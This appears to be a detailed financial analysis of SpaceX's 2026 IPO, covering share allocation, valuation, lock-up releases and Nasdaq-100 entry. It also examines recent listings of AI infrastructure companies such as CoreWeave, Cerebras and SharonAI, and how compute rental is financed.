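On average, individuals received at most 15 cents of stock for every dollar they ordered, and institutions received up to 24 cents if they took 75–80% of the shares. The banks treated small and large orders very differently. Shopifreaks' *SpaceX investors find out their cut of the $1.75T IPO* (2026), a news digest, reports that retail orders below $2,700, the price of 20 shares, were filled completely, while larger ones were capped at 1,000 shares. As a result, 61% of individual investors got everything they asked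 for.

About 1,000 institutions placed orders, according to Quartz (2026). Bloomberg's sources said several of them, including sovereign wealth funds, each received more than $1 billion of stock.

SpaceX also ran public offerings for individuals abroad. It capped its European tranche, which covered Germany, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden, at 55,555,555 shares. These were a tenth of the basic offering and worth $7.5 billion at $135 each. SpaceX told these investors not to expect any shares if they bid less than $135, and it could move unsold shares to buyers elsewhere. The tranche probably ended up well below its cap, because Quartz reported shortly before the pricing that all international buyers together would get less than 10% of the shares, and SpaceX was also selling to the public in the UK, Switzerland, Canada, Australia and Japan.

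Up to another 5%, about 27.8 million shares worth $3.75 billion, went into a directed share programme. Certain employees and people chosen by SpaceX's executives, who could include friends, relatives and business contacts, could buy these shares at the offer price. The shares had no lock-up, so buyers could sell them immediately. Any shares they declined went to the general public.

### The valuation at $135

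SpaceX has two classes of shares, Class A with one vote per share and Class B with ten. The filing lists 7,380,196,910 Class A and 5,695,668,265 Class B shares after the basic offering, a total of 13,075,865,175. At $135 a share, the company was worth $1.765 trillion, which press reports rounded to figures between $1.75 trillion and $1.8 trillion. According to Wang, this made it the seventh most valuable company listed in the US, ahead of Meta and Tesla.

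Investors bought only 4.2% of the company in the basic offering, less than half the average proportion in Ritter's 2025 sample. The offer price was 28% higher than the average of $105.32 that SpaceX paid to buy back a small number of Class A shares between the end of March and 11 May.

The total includes 1.3 billion Class B shares that Elon Musk can vote but has not yet earned. They vest only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and, depending on the block of shares, establishes either a Mars colony of at least a million people or vast data centres beyond Earth. Without these shares, the company was worth $1.59 trillion at the offer price.

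The total leaves out other shares. Employees held options and stock units on about 645 million shares. SpaceX had also agreed to pay the telecoms company EchoStar 262 million shares, plus cash, for radio spectrum, and it had an option to buy the coding company Cursor for about 444 million shares at the offer price. Adding all of these and the over-allotment shares brings the value to about $1.96 trillion, before accounting for what employees would pay to exercise their options. However, SpaceX would own the spectrum and Cursor in return for some of these shares.

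### The dispute over the price

The offer price valued SpaceX at 94.5 times its 2025 revenue of $18.67 billion, and the company lost $4.9 billion that year. Tim Hatt of GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade body, told Reuters that such a multiple was "high by any standard", but that no public company was truly comparable to SpaceX.

Analysts' estimates of SpaceX's share value differed widely. Shopifreaks reports a price target of $190 from the investment bank Oppenheimer and a fair value of about $63 from the research firm Morningstar. A price target is a forecast of the share price, usually for a year ahead, while a fair value is an estimate of what a share is worth now. That difference explains only a small part of the threefold gap, and the rest must come mainly from different expectations about the business.

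To estimate how much growth each price requires, suppose that buyers want a return of 10% a year for ten years, that SpaceX pays no dividends and issues no more shares, and that investors then value it at ten times its annual revenue. That valuation is not harsh, since it would be about 33 times earnings if SpaceX had a 30% profit margin by then.

| Price per share | Value of SpaceX | Multiple of 2025 revenue | Revenue needed in 2035 | Growth needed per year |
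|---|---|---|---|---|
| $63 (Morningstar) | $0.82 trillion | 44 | $214 billion | 28% |
| $135 (offer price) | $1.77 trillion | 95 | $458 billion | 38% |
| $190 (Oppenheimer) | $2.48 trillion | 133 | $644 billion | 42% |

SpaceX's revenue grew by 33% in 2025 and by 15% year on year in the first quarter of 2026. If revenue grew by 33% a year until 2035, buyers at $135 would earn only about 6% a year on these assumptions. The result depends heavily on the final multiple, since growth of 28% a year would be enough at 20 times revenue, but SpaceX would need 48% at 5 times. Even Morningstar's much lower figure allows for a decade of very fast growth.

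Supporters of the price pointed first to Starlink, the satellite internet service, which had 10.3 million subscribers in March 2026, up from 5.0 million a year earlier. Sales grew more slowly because average monthly revenue per subscriber fell from $86 to $66 over the same period. The connectivity business, which includes Starlink, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, and the offer price valued the whole company at about 400 times that. The broker Peel Hunt, quoted in interactive investor's *SpaceX IPO*, called connectivity a genuine, high-margin business and everything else "more speculative", and concluded that the price mattered enormously.

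Much of the value therefore had to come from AI, where SpaceX had one very large contract. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029, with lower payments in the first two months. The full rate comes to $15 billion a year, or 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Adding that $15 billion to 2025 revenue lowers the revenue multiple from 95 to 52.

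The contract is the best evidence that SpaceX could keep growing quickly, but either company can end it with 90 days' notice after the first three months. Even if it runs its full term, it will bring in about $45 billion, less than 3% of the valuation. SpaceX would need many more such customers or a successful AI business of its own, and Wang notes that observers widely regarded xAI as an also-ran to OpenAI and Anthropic.

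SpaceX put its total market opportunity at $28.5 trillion, most of it in AI. It warns in its filing that some of the other industries it hopes to serve, such as passenger transport to Mars and manufacturing in orbit, do not exist yet. Kim Forrest of Bokeh Capital Partners told Wang that buyers were "not really investing in a company" but in the future and in humanity's escape from Earth. Adam Sarhan of 50 Park Investments thought the price was "just about right", but he based this on demand from individual investors and how the market would absorb the shares rather than on what SpaceX might earn.

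## How the shares traded after listing

Analysts valued SpaceX shares at between $63 and $190 each. The market price has varied almost as much, falling from a peak of nearly $226 in the first week to a close of about $108 seven weeks later.

The shares opened at $150 on Friday 12 June, reached $176 that afternoon and closed at $160.95, which made Elon Musk the world's first trillionaire, as NBC Palm Springs' *Wall Street Milestone* (2026) reported. They gained about another 25% over the next two sessions, according to MoneyWeek's *SpaceX share price crashes back to earth following results* (2026). The shares first fell on 17 June, but SpaceX was still the world's sixth-largest company, worth about $2.5 trillion. It then lost $772.8 billion of market value between June and July, a record according to Axios' *SpaceX is testing market gravity* (2026).

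| Date | Closing price | Compared with the $135 offer price | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | $160.95 | +19% | First day of trading |
| 16 June | About $202 | +50% | High of $225.64 during the day |
| 17 June | About $192 | +42% | First fall |
| 31 July | $108.37 | −20% | |
| 4 August | $125.33 | −7% | Second-quarter results, after the close |
| 5 August | $108.27 | −20% | Lowest close up to then |
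| 6 August | $114.92 | −15% | First lock-up release |
| 4 December | $132.01 | −2% | |

The two approximate prices are calculated from percentages in Bloomberg's *SpaceX Shares Fall for First Time Since Blockbuster Debut* (2026). *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date* (Carter, 2026) gives a record close of $211.39 for 16 June, which is hard to reconcile with those prices.

The shares had recovered to roughly $145 by 19 November, when the Associated Press put SpaceX's value near $1.95 trillion. By 4 December they had fallen back below the offer price, and the company was worth about $1.8 trillion.

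### Why a small float magnifies price moves

On the first day, investors could trade only the 639 million shares from the offering, less than 5% of the company. With so few shares available, the price depends on the most enthusiastic buyers. Suppose ten investors each want one million shares, and their maximum prices run from $100 to $190 in steps of $10. If only 2 million shares can trade, the two most enthusiastic investors buy them, at up to $180. If 6 million can trade, the price has to drop to $140 to attract enough buyers, even though nobody has changed their mind about the company.

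Pessimists can normally push a share price down by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. But somebody has to lend the shares, and SpaceX's lock-up agreements bar holders from lending their shares, hedging or shorting. Miller (1977) argued in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* that when short selling is difficult and investors disagree, the price reflects the views of the optimists.

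SpaceX's first week fits this account. According to Sri (2026), in *SPCX Stock Suffers First Post-IPO Drop*, the shares first fell the day after options on them began trading, and the options gave pessimists their first practical way to bet against the company. The timing is weak evidence, since a 5% fall after a rally of nearly 50% can happen without a special cause. By early August, short sellers had found plenty of shares to borrow and had sold about 35% of the float short, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*.

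PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, expected the small float and the large number of individual holders to cause swings of 20–30% on news. The moves around the August results were somewhat smaller. The shares rose 9% on 4 August, fell almost 14% the next day and rose 6% the day after.

### The lock-up schedule

A lock-up makes insiders hold their shares through at least one set of results, so they cannot sell to the public just before a bad quarter. Airbnb, DoorDash, Reddit and Snowflake all staggered or shortened their lock-ups to avoid a rush of sales on a single day, according to Fortune (2026).

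SpaceX staggered its lockups over more than a year. Employees and most early investors held about 4.7 billion shares that become available for sale in stages over 180 days. Certain other shareholders agreed to lockups on about 1.8 billion shares that last into 2027. Musk agreed not to sell any of his shares for 366 days. Goldman Sachs can waive any of these restrictions early.

The table adds the releases in SpaceX's June filing to the shares sold in the offering. The day counts run from the prospectus date, 11 June. The percentages are based on the 13.16 billion shares that existed after the over-allotment option, except in the last two rows, which also count Musk's options on 350 million shares.

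| Date | What sets the date | Newly saleable shares, at most | Largest possible float | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2026 | The offering | 639 million | 0.64 billion | 5% |
| 6 August | Second trading day after second-quarter results | 912 million | 1.55 billion | 12% |
| 20 August | Day 70 | 319 million | 1.87 billion | 14% |
| 9–10 September | Days 90 and 91 | 378 million | 2.25 billion | 17% |
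| 24 September | Day 105 | 328 million | 2.58 billion | 20% |
| 9 October | Day 120 | 328 million | 2.90 billion | 22% |
| 22 October | Second trading day after third-quarter results | 1.3 billion | 4.2 billion | 32% |
| 24 October | Day 135 | 328 million | 4.5 billion | 34% |
| 8 December | Day 180 | 798 million | 5.3 billion | 41% |
| Early 2027 to 17 May 2027 | Two sets of results, days 280 and 340 | 1.06 billion in four steps | 6.4 billion | 49% |
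| 12 June 2027 | Day 366 | 6.4 billion (Musk) and 352 million | 13.1 billion | 97% |
| Summer 2027 | Second trading day after second-quarter results | 352 million | 13.5 billion | 100% |

Another 455.8 million shares would have been released in August if SpaceX had closed at $175.50 or more, at least 30% above the offer price, on five of ten trading days around its results. The condition meant that these shares would reach the market early only if demand was strong. Its drawback was that a weak price in summer would make the winter release bigger. The shares closed below $135 on all ten days, so this block moved to 8 December, and the December release is now 798 million shares instead of 328 million.

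Musk could not quickly sell all 6.4 billion of his shares when his lock-up ends, an event PitchBook calls a "single cliff". That figure appears to include 1.3 billion shares he has not yet earned, because the schedule's figures match the company's total share count only if those shares are counted. US securities rules also limit his unregistered sales in any three months to 1% of the Class A shares (about 74 million at the time of the offering) or the average weekly trading volume, whichever is greater. At early December's pace of trading, the limit would be about 470 million shares, worth some $62 billion. He could sell more if SpaceX registered the sale, which many large holders have the right to request.

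### The first release

Many investors expected the shares to fall on 6 August because the release was larger than the entire float at the time and some holders seemed bound to sell. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that many of them had pledged their shares to pay for homes and other purchases. Jay Ritter, whose IPO tables cover four decades, thought a small further dip was "quite possible".

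SpaceX's share price rose 6.1% despite a large stock unlock. Investors traded more than 255 million shares, roughly four times the average of the previous ten sessions, according to Axios' *SpaceX jumps despite big stock unlock* (2026).

One explanation is that employees had already had chances to sell. In *How SpaceX's most-feared trading day turned into a 6% rally* (Roytburg, 2026), a former employee said that SpaceX had run buybacks roughly every six months for about a decade, so staff were not waiting for their "first dollar back". He knew of no plans for a mass sale. But he also said that the company often cut the amount employees asked to sell to a single-digit percentage of their holdings. Many must still have owned far more SpaceX stock than they wanted, so the buybacks explain the lack of desperate sellers better than the rise in price.

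Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson argued that traders had sold in advance. The shares had slid from about $152 on 9 July towards $110, and short sellers then had to buy shares back to close their bets. This is plausible. If short sellers had borrowed 35% of the float, they owed about 224 million shares, nearly as many as changed hands that day. They did not all buy back at once, but even some of them could have absorbed a lot of selling by employees. But the July slide also had other causes. Chip stocks fell sharply after the SpaceX listing too, and investors were turning against companies that were spending heavily on AI.

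Individual investors also bought. Viraj Patel of Vanda, a research firm that tracks their trades, said in *SpaceX rises 6% after more than 900 million shares are unlocked* that they were more active in SpaceX on 5 and 6 August than on any day since its first three days of trading. The previous day's 14% fall had made the shares cheaper, and SpaceX had announced a factory for AI chips in Texas.

Ivan Feinseth of Tigress Financial Partners said large funds wait for such releases because they can buy a big block from one seller without driving up the price. About 7 million shares were sold in a single trade at the opening bell for roughly $107 each, or about $750 million in total, but this was less than 1% of the shares released. Short covering and purchases by individuals were probably more important.

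### What research has found about lock-ups

Field and Hanka (2001), in *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups*, studied 1,948 lock-ups at US companies. In the three days around the expiry, the shares trailed the market by an average of 1.5%, and average trading volume rose permanently by 40%. Both effects were much larger at venture-backed companies, because venture funds sold more aggressively than executives.

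Even a small average fall when lock-ups expire is puzzling, because investors know the date in advance and the price in an efficient market should adjust long before then. Ritter told Towfighi that prices usually fall at expiry but can rise if holders sell less than investors had feared.

SpaceX's 6% gain is not evidence against the average lock-up effect of 1.5%. Its shares moved by several times that much on each of the three days from 4 August, which would have hidden an effect of that size. The result also depends on the starting date. By the close on 6 August, the shares had risen 6% since 31 July but fallen 8% since 4 August.

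Lock-up expiries can have much larger effects over longer periods on hot stocks with small floats. Ofek and Richardson (2003), in *DotCom Mania*, found that internet stocks underperformed by as much as 33% on average in the long run after their lock-ups ended. They linked the end of the dot-com bubble to an unprecedented number of expiries, which gave pessimists more shares to sell. SpaceX lost almost half of its peak value before its first lock-up release, while its float was still under 5%. A larger float therefore cannot have started the fall, although the prospect of one may have.

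### The later releases

The release on 20 August added 319 million shares, or about a fifth of the float. The price had recovered to around $135 by then, but it fell that week. *SpaceX Stock Drops Below IPO Price as Massive Insider Share Unlock Begins* (Raghunath, 2026) attributes the fall to the new shares. However, the article gives conflicting prices, $137 on 21 August and below $135 at the end of that week.

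The largest release before Musk's came on 22 October, when about 1.3 billion shares became available to sell. According to Carter, the price fell about 9% that day and about 197 million shares traded. Two days earlier, SpaceX had reported strong third-quarter results, including its first profit as a public company.

The price rose when the August release increased the float by 143%, but fell when the October release increased it by 45%. This may be because short sellers had fewer shares to buy back in October. SpaceX timed its largest releases to follow its results, so traders were still reacting to the results when the new shares arrived. That timing is sensible for buyers, because insiders sell only after the public has seen the figures, but it makes the effect of the extra shares almost impossible to isolate.

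The last shares are released from the 180-day lock-up after the market closes on 8 December. They were worth about $105 billion at the 4 December price and amount to more than eight days of average trading. Their release will increase the largest possible float by about 18%.

Trading volume has grown far less than the float. In late July, investors traded about 64 million shares a day, a tenth of the shares available. By early December they were trading an average of 94 million a day, about 2% of the largest possible float. That increase of nearly 50% is close to what Field and Hanka found, even though the float had grown about sevenfold. Many owners of the newly saleable shares evidently kept them.

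### Fast entry to the Nasdaq-100

Some investors had to buy SpaceX shares regardless of their opinion of the company. An index fund holds the shares in an index in proportion to their weights, so it must buy a company's shares when that company joins the index. The Nasdaq-100 consists of the 100 largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. Parameter reports that more than 200 funds with over $800 billion in total track it.

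Until 2026, a newly listed company waited at least three months to join the Nasdaq 100. On 30 March, two days before SpaceX's confidential filing, Nasdaq said it would normally admit very large newcomers after 15 trading days, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX, Big IPOs Are Set to Gain Fast Entry to Nasdaq 100* (2026). The rule took effect on 1 May. To qualify, a company must be big enough to rank among the index's top 40, according to The Rio Times. It joins without replacing another member, so the index has more than 100 companies until the next annual revision.

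SpaceX had reportedly made early entry to the Nasdaq 100 a condition for choosing Nasdaq over the New York Stock Exchange. It joined the index on 7 July, immediately after its fifteenth day of trading (The Pulse of NH, *SpaceX joins the Nasdaq 100, clearing way for potential investment influx*, 2026). CRSP, FTSE Russell and MSCI also added it to their widely used indices within 25 days of listing.

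Nasdaq limits the index weight of companies with a small float. Based on figures in The Deep Dive's *Did Nasdaq Rewrite Its Index Rules for SpaceX?*, a company with a float of 3–5% counts at three times its float, or 9–15% of its market capitalisation. SpaceX therefore had a weight of only about 1% in early August, despite being one of the largest companies in the world.

JPMorgan estimated that index funds bought $4 billion of SpaceX shares to track the Nasdaq-100 (Roytburg, 2026, *A billion SpaceX shares unlock Thursday. Wall Street isn't worried*). A 1% weight in funds worth $800 billion would mean purchases of up to $8 billion. At the early July price, $4–8 billion equals about 4–8% of the float.

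The funds have to buy more shares as the float grows, because SpaceX's weight in the index rises with it. Morningstar's *Why SpaceX's earnings will likely be followed by a wave of stock* notes that SpaceX will take up a growing part of some index investors' portfolios. TD Securities estimated in August that SpaceX's weight could exceed 3.5% after the index's September rebalancing. That would require roughly another $20 billion of purchases, or about a fifth of the value of the shares released on 6 August.

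SpaceX's early entry into the Nasdaq-100 brought in buyers just as insiders became free to sell. Luria called it "a little bit of a bailout", which overstates the size of the demand. PitchBook estimates that index-related buying will absorb only about 8.7% of the shares that become available in the first year. The price fell by more than a quarter in the month after SpaceX joined the index, so the extra demand did not support the price for long.

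### The objection on behalf of savers

Many Americans hold index funds in their 401(k) retirement accounts, and European pension schemes own them too. European Business Magazine's *Wall Street's Index Plumbing Bends to the Trillion-Dollar IPO* (2026) objects that an exchange changed its index to win a listing, and that savers' funds then had to buy the shares whether or not they were worth the price. The Deep Dive adds that the funds got five days' notice and had only 15 days of trading by which to judge a share price that might still be inflated by its early jump.

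Other investors know that index funds will have to buy the shares, and can buy first. In June, trades around index changes earned the hedge fund Millennium roughly $3.6 billion, according to Roytburg. The company can also benefit, because investors will pay more in an IPO if they expect to sell to index funds three weeks later. The Deep Dive cites research finding that fast entry could let newly public companies raise 6% more, at the expense of existing holders. Six percent of SpaceX's basic offering would be $4.5 billion.

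The cost to an individual saver has been small so far. A fund that bought at about $152 in early July had lost 13% on those shares by 4 December, which reduced the value of a fund with a 1% weight in them by about 0.13%. Based on the estimates of $4–8 billion above, all the funds that follow the index lost a total of $0.5–1 billion on their first purchases. Waiting three months would probably have avoided part of that loss, because the shares had fallen to around $135 by late August. But if the price had kept rising, waiting would have cost savers money. An index that leaves out one of the largest companies on its exchange also represents the market poorly, and Bloomberg reported that the asset managers Nasdaq consulted mostly supported the change.

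The objection is stronger in principle. Index investors accept the market price because they assume that many buyers and sellers with different opinions have set it. That assumption is weakest when lock-ups keep 95% of the shares off the market, and the old waiting period gave it time to become more realistic. The limit on small floats reduces how much the funds buy, but not the price they pay.

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the S&P 500, considered a similar fast track and rejected it in June, Parameter reports. The S&P 500 generally requires a company to have traded for 12 months after its IPO. It must also have made a profit in its latest quarter and over its last four quarters combined. In November SpaceX had been trading for only five months, so it was still outside the index even though it was profitable in the third quarter and larger than nearly every member. The waiting period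 ends in June 2027, the same month Musk may first sell his shares.

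## AI infrastructure companies on the stock market

Several companies that sell chips, power equipment and computing capacity to AI developers went public in the US before SpaceX did. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, listed in March 2025. Forgent, which makes power equipment, and SharonAI Holdings, a small compute company, followed in February 2026. The chip designer Cerebras listed in May 2026.

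The largest developers could delay listing because, like SpaceX before its IPO, they could raise money privately. In early 2026, Anthropic raised $30 billion and OpenAI $122 billion, according to See It Market (2026). Few suppliers can raise such sums, and those that rent out compute must pay for chips long before the rent comes in. Equipment makers had other reasons to list. Many were already profitable, investors could compare them with similar listed companies, and some belonged to private-equity funds, which buy companies to sell them later.

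In an April article on See It Market, Christine Short of Wall Street Horizon cited QumulusAI and SharonAI as signs that smaller infrastructure companies were moving faster than the giants. QumulusAI is a poor example because it took at least 197 days to get from filing to trading, compared with 72 for SpaceX. It filed publicly on 31 December 2025, according to Renaissance Capital's *Cloud computing service provider QumulusAI files for a direct listing* (2025), and its shares first traded on 16 July 2026, a month after SpaceX's.

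| Company | What it sells | First US trade | Money raised | First-day move | Latest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Rented compute | 28 March 2025 | $1.5 billion | 0% | About $48 on 4 December (offer price $40) |
| Forgent | Power equipment | 5 February 2026 | $1.5 billion | Not available | About $24 in early December (offer price $27) |
| SharonAI | Rented compute | 18 February 2026 | $125 million | Not available | $23.07 on 4 December (offer price $30) |
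| Cerebras | AI chips | 14 May 2026 | $5.55 billion | +68% | Not available (offer price $185) |
| SK Hynix | Memory chips | 10 July 2026 | $26.5 billion | +12.8% | Below $149, its offer price, later in July |
| QumulusAI | Rented compute | 16 July 2026 | None | No offer price | About $2 in late November |

### Power equipment instead of software

Forgent makes transformers, switchgear and other equipment that brings electricity from the grid to the machines in a data centre. It was the only company to raise more than $1 billion in a US IPO in the first quarter of 2026, according to Renaissance Capital's *1Q 2026 US IPO Market Review* (2026). The offering was 56 million shares at $27 each, the middle of the price range. Forgent's private-equity owner, Neos Partners, sold 70% of the shares (Renaissance Capital, 2026), so only about $450 million of the $1.5 billion went to Forgent.

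The fear of AI that hurt software companies that quarter did not apply to Forgent, because AI cannot replace a transformer and Forgent can sell its equipment whichever developer succeeds. Forgent was also helped by its growth, with revenue up 89% to $1.42 billion and profit up almost fivefold to $73 million in the fiscal year that ended in mid-2026, according to Stock Analysis' *Forgent Power Solutions, Inc. (FPS)*. It was also lucky to list about a week before the February sell-off in technology shares stalled other offerings. Software-related IPOs began to return in June, when the mobile-advertising company Liftoff finally listed.

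Investors' interest in "AI-resistant" businesses did not support Forgent's shares for long. The shares were at $59.03 on 12 June, the day SpaceX began trading, and peaked at $66 during the year. By early December they had fallen to about $24, 11% below the offer price.

Forgent's shares fell even though its revenue rose 69% in the quarter to September and it raised its forecast for the fiscal year to June 2027, saying that existing orders covered all of it. A surprise change of finance chief probably hurt the shares, but the bank KeyBanc cut its price target mainly because valuations had fallen across the data-centre business. Investors seem to doubt that Forgent will win the orders it needs for the period after mid-2027.

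### Memory and AI chips

SK Hynix was already one of South Korea's largest listed companies when it sold shares in New York. It is the leading maker of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit close to an AI processor and feed it data quickly. The company reported a 56.4% share of the world market, according to Converge Digest.

Americans bought American depositary receipts (ADRs), certificates that a bank issues against foreign shares, each representing a tenth of a Korean share. SK Hynix's shares already traded in Seoul, so the company had a market price to start from, and it set the offer price of $149 at 3% above that day's Korean close. Renaissance Capital reported in *SK hynix prices US IPO at $149* (2026) that three investment firms, Baillie Gifford, Coatue and Situational Awareness Partners, had indicated in advance that they would buy $7 billion of the $26.5 billion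 offering.

SK Hynix's US listing was the largest ever by a foreign company, according to Fortune (2026). The company planned to spend the money on factories, but Morningstar's *SK Hynix* doubted that funding them was the listing's main purpose. The sale raised only about 2.4% of the company's $1.1 trillion value at the offer price. The ADRs closed their first day at $168.01 and fell below the offer price within weeks. Renaissance Capital listed them with SpaceX among that summer's disappointing new shares. In the same week, the data-centre operator Csquare and the nuclear-fuel company Standard Nuclear had weak debuts.

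Cerebras, which designs AI chips that compete with Nvidia's, took two attempts to go public. It first filed in September 2024 and withdrew a year later, according to Pipeline Road (2026). devtake's *Cerebras priced its IPO at $185 and closed at $311* reports that a US security review of an investor from Abu Dhabi had delayed the first offering. By the time Cerebras listed, investors were far keener on AI hardware. The company had by then raised $2.85 billion in private equity funding, and most of its private capital had arrived within the past year.

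Cerebras first aimed for $115–125 a share, raised the range to $150–160 and then sold 30 million shares at $185. Investors had ordered more than 20 times that number, according to Quartz (2026). The shares opened at $350 and closed at $311.07, according to Morningstar's *Cerebras sees blockbuster demand, setting stage for US AI IPO frenzy*. Buyers at the offer price had a paper gain of $3.8 billion at the close, in line with Ritter's findings on offerings priced above their range.

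### Two very small compute companies

QumulusAI went public through a direct listing. Existing shareholders registered 39.5 million shares for sale without an underwriter, and the company raised no money, according to Renaissance Capital's *Cloud computing service provider QumulusAI completes its Nasdaq direct listing* (2026). At the time, it ran just over 800 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) at three sites. It lost $93.7 million in 2025 on revenue of $11.85 million.

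Stock Analysis' *QumulusAI, Inc. (QMLS)* records a high of $38 for the shares and a price of about $2 in late November. The November price valued the company at $69 million, close to the $72 million implied by its earlier private share sales when it filed. The business had grown considerably since the filing. QumulusAI took in more revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025, and customers had signed contracts for another $515 million, but investors evidently expected little of that money to reach shareholders.

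SharonAI apparently became public by merging with a SPAC, since Tickergate's *SharonAI Holdings Stock (NASDAQ:SHAZ)* lists its former name as Roth CH Holding. Its shares first traded over the counter, through dealers instead of on an exchange. The company moved to Nasdaq by selling 4,166,666 new shares at $30 each, and Sharon AI (2026) announced the offering on the day Nasdaq trading began.

SharonAI lost $39.6 million in 2025 on revenue of $1.6 million, according to American Companies (2026). It later signed a five-year, $1.25 billion contract with ESDS Software Solutions, worth nearly 800 times its 2025 revenue. Equibles' *SHAZ · SharonAI Holdings Inc* shows that its closing share price ranged from $17.52 to $92.70 between February and early October. On 4 December the shares fell 13.6% to $23.07, which still valued the company at $888 million, according to YCharts' *SharonAI Holdings, Inc.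 (SHAZ)*.

Another direct listing, by the bitcoin miner and cloud company Ionic Digital, was due on 28 July. Ionic had already raised $400 million from institutions in June, according to Renaissance Capital's *Cloud infrastructure company Ionic Digital announces Nasdaq direct listing* (2026). The direct listings let Ionic's and QumulusAI's shareholders sell their shares but raised no money for chips.

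### How renting out compute works

Companies that specialise in renting out AI chips are often called neoclouds. The business runs roughly as follows.

1. **Sign a customer.** Contracts usually last several years, often on "take-or-pay" terms, under which the customer pays whether or not it uses the chips. QumulusAI signed two three-year contracts of this kind worth $240.9 million for more than 2,000 Nvidia chips. That comes to at most about $40,000 per chip a year, or $4.60 an hour.
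2. **Borrow against the contract.** In August 2026 Lambda (2026), a private neocloud, announced a $926 million loan to buy chips for one customer with a solid credit rating. It agreed to pay three percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark overnight rate, or a little under 7% at the time. Lenders accept such a rate largely because they trust the customer to pay.
3. **Buy the chips.** The neocloud pays for them up front, while the customer pays over several years.
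4. **Build or lease a site with enough power.** QumulusAI leases space in other companies' data centres, under agreements that run for five or ten years.
5. **Collect the rent.** Out of this the company pays for electricity, the site, staff and interest.
6. **Repay the loan before the chips lose their value.** Newer chips do more work for the same money and electricity, so customers will eventually pay less for old ones.

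QumulusAI finances many of its chips with three-year leases, which match its three-year customer contracts. Its site agreements last longer, so in the fourth year it will still owe rent on the sites and will need new customer contracts to cover it.

A longer contract protects the neocloud against falling rents, but the customer usually wants a lower price in return. SharonAI's five-year contract covers about 8,000 chips, according to Webull's *SharonAI Expands AI Cloud With $1.25B Australian Deal*, and works out at around $31,000 per chip a year. The difference between this and QumulusAI's price is consistent with that trade-off, although the two companies may also offer different services.

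### Chips that earn for three years or six

Suppose a neocloud spends $100 million on chips and related equipment. Its shareholders put in $30 million, and it borrows the other $70 million at 10%, repaid in three equal annual payments of $28.1 million. A three-year contract brings in $40 million a year, and power, the site and staff cost $10 million a year. That leaves $30 million a year before the loan payment and $1.9 million for shareholders after it.

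At the end of the third year, the contract expires and the company has no debt. The shareholders' return then depends almost entirely on what the company can earn from the old chips. The table excludes taxes and any resale value of the chips.

| Years four to six | Total cash to shareholders over six years | Return on their $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Same rent, $40 million a year | $95.6 million | 28% a year |
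| Half the rent, $20 million a year | $35.6 million | 4% a year |
| No rent and no running costs | $5.6 million | Loss of more than 80% |

The lenders get all their money back in each case, but if the rent halves, the cash left for shareholders falls by two thirds because running costs stay the same. A neocloud's lenders and shareholders can therefore judge the same contract very differently.

The interest rate matters almost as much. At 16%, each loan instalment would be $31.2 million, more than the $30 million left from the contract after running costs. The company would then need money from elsewhere to cover the instalment, even if its customer paid every bill on time.

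Reported profits also depend on how long a company assumes its chips will last. Depreciation spreads the purchase cost over the equipment's expected useful life. Over six years, the yearly charge in this example is $16.7 million, and the company reports a profit of $13.3 million before interest. Over three years, the charge is $33.3 million, and the company reports a loss of $3.3 million, although it generates the same cash. CoreWeave assumed six years in its accounts at the time of its IPO.

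Nobody can yet say which assumption is right for the newest chips, because Nvidia's Blackwell generation reached customers only in late 2024. Critics quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) say that each new generation reduces the value of the last and forces neoclouds to spend heavily again. By contrast, the investment bank B. Riley listed among QumulusAI's strengths its ability to reprice contracts as rental rates rose. Rising rents suggest that compute is scarce, and while it is, customers will rent even old chips. But current rents are weak evidence of what rents will be in 2030, after several more years of construction.

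### CoreWeave since its IPO

CoreWeave's IPO had a weak start. The company sold shares at $40, below its planned range of $47–55, and they closed their first day at $40. They reached $187 within months. By 5 December 2025 they had fallen to $88.30, according to Marketlog's *CoreWeave, Inc. (CRWV)*.

A year later, CoreWeave's shares were lower still, closing at $54.62 on 3 December 2026, according to YCharts' *CoreWeave, Inc. (CRWV)*. They fell 12.23% the next day, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Falls 12.23% as AI-Linked Shares Retreat Alongside Major Indexes* (2026). That leaves them at about $48. Investors who bought in the IPO and held on have made about 20%, while those who bought at the peak have lost almost three quarters of their money.

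CoreWeave's revenue has consistently grown quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, it rose 168% to $3.66 billion, while the company's net loss grew from $110 million to $709 million (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). CoreWeave planned capital expenditure of $35–39 billion for the year, nearly three times its expected revenue. The $1.5 billion it raised in its IPO would cover about two weeks of that spending.

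CoreWeave has therefore depended on debt. It owed $35.6 billion at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), and around $50 billion by mid-October, according to BNN Bloomberg. Even at 8%, a year's interest on $50 billion would be $4 billion, while the company forecasts adjusted operating income of about $1.3 billion for 2026.

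In October investors began to doubt that CoreWeave could keep borrowing. The yield on bonds it had issued in June rose from 9.675% at issue to about 15%, and the yield on another issue passed 16%. The shares fell 15.5% on 14 October. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) found no clear trigger, though high inflation figures had pushed up interest rates that morning. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, told staff that markets sometimes misunderstand a new kind of company and act irrationally.

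Insurance against a CoreWeave default cost about 10% of the insured debt a year. BNN Bloomberg translated this into a nearly 63% chance that the company would default within five years. That is probably too high, because sellers of this insurance charge extra for taking on the risk. The 63% figure matches a calculation that leaves out this extra charge and assumes creditors recover half their money.

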